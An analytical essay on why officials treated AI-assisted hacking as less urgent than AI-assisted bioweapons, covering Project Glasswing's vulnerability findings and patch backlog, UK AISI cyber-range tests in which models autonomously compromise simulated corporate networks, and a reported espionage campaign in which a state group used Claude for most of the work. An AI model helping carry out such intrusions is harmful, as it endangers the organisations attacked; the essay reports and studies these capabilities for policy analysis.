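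Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that hacking favours the attacker and nine that it favours the defender, then asked how AI might change each of them. For example, defenders design their own networks and can watch what happens on them, but attackers choose the time and the target. He identified 44 expected effects but no overall winner, because AI would improve some aspects of defence and worsen others. He called his assessments preliminary, and the paper supports monitoring the problem more than it supports dismissing it.

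### What defenders have achieved

The best evidence before 2026 that AI helps defenders came from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by the Pentagon's DARPA. Teams built systems that had to find and repair vulnerabilities in real open-source software without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws. In the final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced patches for 11 of them.

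The repair rate for the planted flaws was about 80%, well above the 50% that defenders need in the adjusted model. But a computer can score a patch as soon as it arrives in a contest, while in ordinary use someone responsible for the software has to decide whether to trust it.

AI kept getting better at finding software flaws. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Two months later, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing alongside Claude Mythos Preview. The project gave about 50 organisations access to the model so they could search important software for flaws before attackers had equally capable tools.

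Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in the first month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Mozilla has argued that AI could eventually put an end to zero-days, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*.

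In June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It later counted at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities found between April and July, based on a survey that only some partners answered (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026). Outsiders can't check this number, and it covers flaws found, not flaws fixed. Cornelißen (2026) fairly points out in *Glasswing* that public records could also understate repairs, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco may be quietly fixing their own products.

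### Proofs instead of searches

In October 2026 Anthropic reported on formal verification, a kind of defence that doesn't depend on finding every flaw. It uses a mathematical proof to establish that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers, and a computer checks each step. An ordinary test only shows whether the program fails on the inputs it was run on.

Formal proofs about software used to take experts years. Verifying the core of one small operating system, seL4, took about 20 person-years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes the method as too expensive for almost everyone. Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which also uncovered bugs that people had missed for years (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). For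 one library, Claude proved that certain test programs could not crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

This changes the race that Garfinkel and Dafoe described. Attackers and defenders can both use a tool that finds flaws, but a proof that a program has no flaws of a certain kind is almost useless to an attacker. If developers could routinely prove this before releasing software, they could reach the bottom row of the table for those flaws without first winning the race.

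The proofs protect only against the failures they cover. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, point out in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that a proof applies to a particular model of the program and a specification, meaning a precise statement of what the program should do. If the specification for a hospital's records system doesn't forbid strangers from reading the files, the system can satisfy it and still leak them. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in specifying the right thing to prove.

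### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

Anthropic also scans open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. This work gives outsiders their best view of how many flaws get fixed. Anthropic (2026) reported on its public dashboard that its models had flagged 37,966 possible vulnerabilities by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, who had released patches for 629.

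A much lower figure circulated in the press. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, the itemised list behind the dashboard. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) listed another 4,866 as reported but not fixed, which makes the repair rate about 4%. Cornelißen compared the two sets of numbers and found that the 217 were part of the 629, so VulnCheck had left out patches that Anthropic counted elsewhere. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain some of its tone.

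The better estimate is therefore about 12%, and either rate is far below half. But Anthropic's records contributed to the confusion. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), by VulnCheck's researcher on the subject, had pointed out the same mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger showed 202.

On 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 patches, according to dashboard figures reproduced by Openwall (2026), an open-source security project. By November, the share with a patch had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Maintainers patched about 23 a week on average, while Anthropic reported about another 149 a week. If the reports had stopped in November, clearing the backlog at that patching rate would have taken nearly four years.

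Some of the backlog is harmless. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a finder publishes the details, so many reports were still within their deadline. Others describe bugs that maintainers will reasonably never fix, because no attacker could reach the code. Claude also tends to overrate severity. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

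Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool used on a huge number of devices, received 45 reports from Anthropic in the autumn. Of the first 34 he assessed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, Poireault reported. Reports like these give attackers little to work with, but checking them takes time that maintainers could have spent on real flaws. By May some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down. Others had asked for unreviewed reports, and Anthropic had sent 1,129 of those. In October it launched a scanner that sends unreviewed reports to projects that sign up, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*. These projects no longer have to wait for reports to be reviewed before they are sent, but their maintainers have to do the checking.

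Repairs have gone much faster where an organisation owns the code and can pay people to fix it. Mozilla fixed all 271 of its Firefox flaws. Business customers used a less capable Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, which Anthropic attributed largely to the fact that they were fixing their own code. By the end of November Anthropic had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). So AI already helps some defenders a great deal, but mostly those who were well defended to begin with.

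### Twice as many exploited flaws

The public catalogue of known vulnerabilities grew very fast in 2026. VulnCheck counted 93,450 new entries by 9 November. Clubic, a French technology site, reported more than 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the number for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributed most of the rise to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

If the percentage of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stays steady while the total grows much larger, defenders have more exploited vulnerabilities to deal with. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit 700 of 50,000 vulnerabilities, but 1,400 of 100,000.

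This means that a hospital's technicians have about twice as many urgent repairs to make, usually without twice as many people to make them. The number of victims has not necessarily doubled, because a gang that moves from one flaw to another may rob the same number of companies as before, and many entries in the catalogue describe old flaws that were already dangerous before they were listed.

There is little sign that attackers have made much use of the vulnerabilities Anthropic's models found. VulnCheck had traced 442 catalogue entries to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two of them. At the usual exploitation rate of 1.4%, there would be about six. The number may rise because many of the entries were only weeks or months old, but the low count is the best evidence in these figures against the more alarming accounts of AI hacking.

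### The years in between

In May, Anthropic said it expected models like Mythos Preview to make software far safer eventually, because developers would catch bugs before release. Until then, it saw new risks because people were finding vulnerabilities quickly but patching them slowly.

Releasing a patch can make the next few days more dangerous. Attackers can compare the new version of a program with the old one to find the flaw, then attack everyone who has not updated. AI makes that comparison quicker. Anthropic's figure of 629 counts flaws for which a patch exists, but the company warns that users may not have installed the patches. WannaCry spread among computers whose owners had not installed an available patch.

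The systems that run machinery are the hardest to patch quickly. A controller in a water plant may stay in service for decades, and its maker may have stopped supporting it or gone out of business. Even when a patch exists, installing it can mean shutting down the plant. AI can find flaws in these controllers as easily as in other systems, but the owner may have no way to fix them. The owner can keep the controller off the internet, replace it, or make sure that people can run the plant by hand. Martin counts manual operation among the safeguards that have so far kept cyberattacks from causing a catastrophe. Kovacs reported that Anthropic started a programme with 11 firms in October to help defend industrial equipment, but better AI models do not get old controllers replaced any sooner.

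Starting in January 2027, Anthropic also plans to cut the disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days, according to EconoTimes. A shorter deadline puts pressure on maintainers who could move faster and protects users from flaws that attackers are likely to find soon anyway. But for a volunteer with hundreds of unread reports, it mostly means the details become public sooner.

### How much weight the argument could bear

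Before 2026, AI's value to defenders was a decent reason to treat hacking differently from biological weapons. According to Withers, AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers, and by the summer of 2025 DARPA's contest had shown that machines could both find and repair software flaws. A general ban on AI models that could find vulnerabilities would have deprived defenders of these benefits, while stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent had no comparable drawback.

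The argument that AI helps defenders was a weaker reason to have no cyber threshold, which is how Anthropic used it in its policy. Garfinkel and Dafoe had pointed out in 2019 that better searching for vulnerabilities could help attackers first, and nobody knew whether the world was past that stage. Defenders also benefit most when they get a new model before attackers do, which requires a company to test the model before release and hold it back if it is too good at hacking. A capability threshold commits the company to doing this in advance, so the case for giving defenders a head start was also a case for having a threshold.

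Project Glasswing was such a head start, and Anthropic's later access rules suggest that restrictions need not apply equally to everyone. The Hacker News describes a test of 50 hacking tasks on Claude Opus 5.5. The safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for users Anthropic had approved for defensive work. They blocked none for users approved to carry out authorised test attacks, and the model completed 34 of those users' tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards. Some defenders, such as a volunteer maintainer or a small hospital, may never apply for approval. But vetting undermines the claim that any restriction must hurt defenders more than criminals.

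By late 2026, the argument that AI helps defenders no longer justified giving cyber risk less weight. Defenders were getting a great deal of help, and the security proofs make the long-run case for defense stronger than it was in 2023. But maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported, and much of the world's machinery could not be patched quickly. Anthropic wrote in May that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of models like Mythos Preview, and that many companies would soon have such models.

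## Was AI simply not good enough at hacking until 2026?

No AI model of 2023 could do what Mythos Preview did, and test results mostly support the claim that AI was bad at hacking then. The simplest explanation for why officials worried less about hacking than about biology is that they had no reason to be alarmed until AI got better at hacking. But in 2023 nobody had shown that AI could give much help to someone making a bioweapon either.

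### From school exercises to espionage

Researchers often measure hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player must break into a system to find hidden text. AI did badly at these in 2024. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) that the model solved 19% of high-school-level challenges, none at college level and 1% at professional level. Stanford researchers built Cybench (2024), a test made up of 40 tasks from professional competitions. The best model solved 17.5% of them without hints, and none that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

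The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked AI models' hacking abilities since 2023. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described the best models of two years earlier as barely able to complete beginner-level tasks.

A more worrying result came from the 2024 paper *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, in which Richard Fang and colleagues gave GPT-4 published descriptions of 15 known vulnerabilities and it exploited 87% of them. Without the descriptions, it exploited only 7%. So AI could already threaten organisations that were slow to install patches, but it was poor at finding vulnerabilities by itself.

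AI hacking improved quickly but unevenly in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, one AI system placed in the top 3% of a hacking competition for high-school students but solved none of the challenges in a professional one. Later that year, GPT-5 came 25th in one of the hardest competitions, ahead of about 93% of the field.

In 2025, hackers were using AI in real attacks as well as in competitions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September. Anthropic was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind it. The group used Claude against roughly thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in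 at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude sometimes reported login details that did not exist or presented public information as secret, and Anthropic considered such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

These figures come from Anthropic alone, which could see only how people used its own model. The company also corrected its account the next day, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands in total, often several per second. Even read cautiously, though, the account counts against the idea that the ability arrived only in 2026, because a group probably working for a major state had relied on AI for most of a real operation about seven months before Mythos Preview appeared.

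The disclosure did not make cyber risk the entry point for catastrophic AI concern. In February 2026, about three months after disclosing the campaign, Anthropic dropped cyber operations from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Whatever its reason, the company can hardly have believed AI was useless to serious hackers.

Also in February, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI could not yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously. They knew of no real attack that AI had conducted from start to finish. In research settings, AI systems lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple mistakes. This was a fair summary of the evidence published before December 2025, but it was out of date within about two months.

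### What a simulated network measures

Capture-the-flag challenges test skills separately, while a real attack can take dozens of steps, each depending on earlier ones. To test whether a model can put the steps together, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with vulnerabilities arranged into a chain. The model gets a goal and initial access to the network, and has to reach the goal without help.

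One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, ending with control of the whole network. AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

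The number of steps in an attack helps explain why the ability seemed to arrive so suddenly. Because the chances of success at each step multiply, a model that completes each of 32 steps 90% of the time would finish about 3% of its attempts. At 95% it would finish 19%, and at 99% about 72%. Real attacks don't fit this calculation exactly, since some steps are harder than others and a model can often try again. But a fairly small gain in reliability at each step can turn a model that almost never finishes into one that usually does. An official waiting to see a complete attack would have seen years of failure and then had very little warning.

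The Last Ones was easier to attack than many real networks. It had no security staff or common defensive software, and actions that would have set off alarms carried no penalty for the model. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The scores kept rising. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also completed Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial systems. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026 it had shortened the doubling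 time to 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, though AISI could not tell whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It had stronger security controls, and the builders did not deliberately leave a way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke in.

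| AISI's report | Model | Range | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
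| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Twelve runs are a small sample, but a model with a 75% success rate would succeed in all twelve only about 3% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

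AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's other limitations. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team responding to the attack. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, roughly what an intruder with a foothold would have. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no real users or cloud systems, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search through. AISI still treated the result as a minimum because it thought the models could probably do more than the test showed.

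Another outside test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, used real software and hardware and found a clearer limit. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "elite". Still, AI agents had already carried out real intrusions by this time, including one in July at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

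### What anyone knew about biology in 2023

Officials worried about AI's use in biological weapons without proof that it could help, so a lack of proof alone doesn't explain why they worried less about hacking. When Sunak and Biden gave biological weapons special attention in October 2023, nobody had published a controlled study showing that chatbots helped people make them. Anthropic had released few details of its own work with biosecurity experts. The best-known public evidence was a classroom exercise at MIT, described by Emily Soice and colleagues (2023), in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots about causing a pandemic. The exercise had no comparison group, so it could not measure uplift, the ability a person gains from AI beyond what existing tools provide.

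Ten days before Sunak's speech, RAND researchers reported in an interim study that the language models they tested gave no explicit instructions for making a biological weapon but did offer guidance that could help someone plan an attack. The full results appeared in January 2024 in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Twelve small teams had seven weeks to plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with one of two chatbots as well. Experts scored the plans on a nine-point scale. Compared with the internet-only teams, teams with one chatbot scored 0.12 points higher and teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

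The experts did not consider any of the plans viable. A forum summary, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*, notes that RAND also did not test whether the teams could have carried them out.

OpenAI published its own study less than a week later. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither increase was statistically significant.

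The chatbots may still have been useful. Walsh (2024) noted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the same differences might have been statistically significant with many more participants. But these experiments, the best available, gave no clear evidence of uplift, and governments kept worrying about biology anyway.

### Stronger evidence, still mixed

The case for concern about biology became stronger in 2025. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. In a small trial by Anthropic, people using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high on plans to acquire a biological weapon as people with only the internet. That result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model with stronger safeguards. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues,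 2026) reports that such trials had typically involved only eight to ten participants.

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger study with 57 novices, who worked on biology problems at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the comparison favored the novices because they had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could provide.

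A trial in a real laboratory gave a much less alarming result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) followed 153 people with little laboratory experience for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 as they worked on harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

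Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show what later models could do.

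In early 2026, AI could clearly help novices answer difficult questions about biology, but how much it helped them do the work was uncertain. The evidence about hacking was stronger because it included a real espionage operation. If AI's demonstrated ability had decided which danger officials worried about most, cyber risk should have moved ahead of biology by the end of 2025.

Cyber risk may have failed to become the entry point partly because hacking is easier to test than biology. Researchers can let a model attack a simulated company, but they can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that laws and treaties push researchers towards harmless substitutes, and that much of the relevant data is secret. A score of 0% on college-level hacking challenges is reassuring, but a poor result on a substitute biology task leaves open whether the model would do better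 on the real one, so a company can keep saying that it cannot rule out the danger. This probably helped to keep biology near the top of the list of concerns, although no official is known to have given it as a reason.

### Did officials judge the trend instead?

Defenders of the capability explanation can reply that officials were judging future models, not the ones that existed at the time. Governments have to prepare for what they expect and for the worst that might happen. Amodei's warning to the Senate in July 2023 was a forecast about the next two or three years. OpenAI similarly said in 2026 that it had first published its safety framework in December 2023, "well before" models approached the most dangerous levels, so that it could plan what to do when they did. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts too early may adopt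 bad rules and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

This is a good defence of what officials did about biology. But officials could have looked ahead on cyber risk too, so AI's poor hacking in 2023 was no reason to set it aside. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues already expected AI to automate the search for vulnerabilities.

The reply works better if officials expected the two abilities to develop at different speeds, and there is some evidence that they did. The heads of AI companies were telling them that biological help was a few years away. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected AI mostly to improve existing techniques, and as late as May 2025 it thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. An official who believed both forecasts would reasonably have put biology first. The centre's assessments came after the speeches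 and orders of 2023, so they can't have caused the original ranking, but they may show what security officials already thought.

The cyber forecast looks too cautious in hindsight. Zero Energy was only a simulation, but AI was attacking networks at a level few people had expected so soon. Amodei's forecast is harder to judge. Hong and colleagues ran their trial two years after his testimony, at the early end of his range, and found no clear increase in the number of novices who could finish the work.

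The argument about worst cases doesn't depend on AI's ability. Suppose an official took even a small chance of an AI-assisted biological attack seriously because it might kill millions, but wanted firmer evidence about hacking because it mostly costs money. That official was comparing consequences, which may well be the right way to rank the two dangers. In that case, the size of the feared harm explains why hacking caused less concern.

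The late arrival of strong AI hacking ability explains much of the change in 2026. Officials became much more concerned about AI hacking soon after Mythos Preview appeared, and if a model like it had existed in 2023, cyber risk might well have been the entry point. But timing doesn't explain why cyber risk had to wait for such a model when governments took up biological risk before anyone had run a controlled experiment, and kept it near the top of their list after the first two experiments found no significant effect.

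## Who gained and who lost from a warning about AI and cyberattacks?

AI's abilities alone do not explain why governments worried about biology before hacking, so this section considers who brought them each warning. People are more willing to raise an alarm when it helps them, or at least does them no harm. But a determined critic can find a selfish reason for almost anything a company says about AI, so a group's actions, such as fighting a rule or paying for a study, are better evidence than its presumed motives.

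### Companies that sell protection

CrowdStrike (2026), one of the largest security companies, announced on 26 August that it had just had the best quarter in its history. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, said "the Mythos moment" had persuaded the mass market that AI needs security, and he called securing AI the company's largest opportunity ever. Constellation Research's *Cybersecurity vendors ride Mythos-inspired spending wave* describes other vendors with similar stories.

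Security companies were already selling AI products in 2023, when Microsoft announced Security Copilot and CrowdStrike announced Charlotte, both AI assistants for defenders. Fear of AI attacks helps sell such products, while a broad limit on models with hacking skills could make the products worse. Vendors would therefore have a motive to talk about the threat and stay quiet about limits. This motive is only presumed, because there is no known record of a security company lobbying in 2023 against rules on AI models' hacking abilities.

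A restriction on access to AI can also be better for a security company than no restriction, if the company is exempt and most of its rivals are not. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, CrowdStrike was one of them. Frenette (2026), in *AI Just Put Cybersecurity Back in Rally Mode*, told investors that this access would strengthen CrowdStrike's products.

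Security vendors have an obvious reason to exaggerate the threat. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from MIT's business school, is an embarrassing example. It stated that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Its title page disclosed that two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk.

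The paper counted 2,811 attacks and linked 2,272 of them to eight gangs that it said used AI. The 2,272 includes every attack by those gangs, whether or not AI played any part in it. The paper also wrongly gave WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of these gangs, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and said it contained no evidence that they used AI, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). MIT Sloan took the paper down and said it was making updates after recent reviews. It also removed references to the paper from its article, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*. Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that gangs were increasingly using AI and that someone should find a way to measure this.

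There is no public evidence that anyone inflated the figure to sell software, and careless counting would explain it equally well. The people who exposed its flaws also worked in security, so security professionals do not welcome every frightening claim that might bring them customers.

### Researchers who publish flaws

Many independent security researchers believe that sharing flaws openly makes software safer, because it pushes software makers to fix them and lets other researchers learn from them. Researchers often write a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real, so a rule against exploits can apply to people who report flaws as well as people who sell them to dictators.

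These researchers defended that belief in a long dispute over the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement through which 41 countries then coordinated their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Each country writes and enforces its own rules. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) traces the dispute to the Arab Spring, which revealed that repressive governments were using Western surveillance software against dissidents. Human rights groups pressed for limits, and in 2013 Britain and France got "intrusion software" added to the list of controlled items.

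The definition of intrusion software covered software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a computer's protections, and then extracts or changes data or makes a program follow outside instructions. Countries agreed to control the tools for creating, delivering and operating such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) points out that the wording could also cover much ordinary security work, such as automatic scanning for vulnerabilities.

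The fight began in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department proposed rules to carry out the agreement. Companies would have needed a licence to export penetration-testing products, which organisations use to attack their own networks to find weak points. Sending an exploit abroad, or even giving it to a foreign colleague, might have required one too.

*Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research* (Lemos, 2015) reported that Symantec, FireEye, Cisco and Google all objected to the rules. Researchers with no product to sell objected too. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told the department that the rules were vague and would damage American defenders. *Adding exploits to Wassenaar was a mistake if you care about security* (2015) argued that governments would gain coercive power over public research, and that researchers would publish less even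 if no government ever used that power.

The department received almost 300 comments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021). The department withdrew the proposal within about two months, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate. It failed to persuade them in December 2016 but won changes a year later. The new, narrower text covered software designed for the "command and control" of intrusion software, and it exempted technology that people exchange to report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. Symantec told CyberScoop that the definition was still far too broad. The American rule appeared in October 2021 with a licence exemption for most destinations, and the bureau expected it to have minimal impact.

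Although none of this concerned AI, it is good evidence that the profession would have fought a broad limit on models that find vulnerabilities, but not that it did so in 2023. The closest example from the period is an open letter of March 2024, in which hundreds of AI and security researchers who wanted more access to models asked AI companies for legal protection for good-faith testing.

Biologists have also resisted limits. In 2012 the virologist Ron Fouchier applied under protest for an export licence that the Dutch government required before he published work on making bird flu spread between ferrets. But biology also had separate biosecurity specialists, whose job was to worry about what such research might enable. In computer security, the people who best understood the danger often needed the dangerous tools for their work.

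### Agencies that attack as well as defend

The NSA and GCHQ break into foreign networks as well as protecting their own countries', so a flaw in widely used software can be valuable to them until someone fixes it. The United States uses a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide what to do with such flaws. The Trump administration published the process's charter in November 2017, after people in the technology industry had demanded more openness, especially since the Shadow Brokers' leak of NSA hacking tools (Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*, 2017).

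The process starts when an agency learns of a vulnerability that is not publicly known. It submits the flaw to a secretariat run by the NSA, and other agencies have five working days to say whether they have a stake in the decision. A board then weighs the case. Its members come from the intelligence agencies and the military, but also from departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. They consider how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and what the government could learn by exploiting it. If they can't agree, they vote. If they decide to keep the flaw secret, they must look at it again within a year.

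*Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosing software flaws unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using them. The White House cybersecurity coordinator defended keeping some flaws, arguing that the government needed a way to act against very capable adversaries who might otherwise go undiscovered. The results are hard to check because the government's first public count said it had disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in the 2023 fiscal year, but not how many it had kept.

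GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre published warnings about AI and hacking in 2024 and 2025, even though GCHQ wants that capability itself and so might have been slow to call it a danger to the world. The centre did not ask for limits on AI models, but its mandate is as good an explanation for that as any hidden motive.

It is also unclear whether the agencies would gain or lose from a warning. If cheap AI models help everyone find the flaws that the NSA keeps secret, those flaws become less valuable to the NSA, which gives it a reason to want the best models kept scarce. A limit on AI companies would have little effect on the agencies if it exempted their own work, and governments usually include such exemptions. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes.

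With biological weapons, unlike cyberattacks, an official in 2023 could ask AI companies to block help with making them without a colleague objecting, because no American or British agency had an official interest in AI that could provide that help. President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans such weapons.

### The biosecurity community

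People who warned about AI and biological weapons had a generous funder interested in both subjects. Open Philanthropy, financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had treated pandemics and advanced AI as two of the main catastrophic risks since the 2010s. It funded work at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and other biosecurity groups, and much of the research on AI safety. Many specialists in the two fields therefore knew each other before ChatGPT was released.

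They also reached officials early. *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (Riley Griffin, Bloomberg, 2024) describes a 2023 White House briefing by Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector whose firm had tested Claude for Anthropic. He brought test tubes containing the unassembled ingredients for a pathogen and explained that a chatbot had helped him choose them. Nobody could have given an equally frightening demonstration of AI hacking that year. At the Senate hearing in July, Amodei appeared with two AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and no one from computer security.

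Critics thought this influence was excessive. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of fellows working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. The critics he quoted said the network drew attention away from present harms to speculative catastrophes, and that the licensing rules it favoured would protect the leading AI companies from competition. In December he reported that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft parts of Biden's executive order.

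*Propaganda or Science* (2023), by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, traced the citations in policy papers in favor of restricting openly available AI models because of bioterrorism. It found that the papers relied on a few weak studies, several of which had the same funder.

Horizon replied that its funders had no part in choosing, training or placing its fellows, and RAND defended the independence of its research. Less than three months after Biden signed the order, RAND published the experiment in which chatbots made no significant difference to plans for a biological attack. This supports RAND's defense, because a think tank that was only producing alarm for its funder would have had little reason to publish that result.

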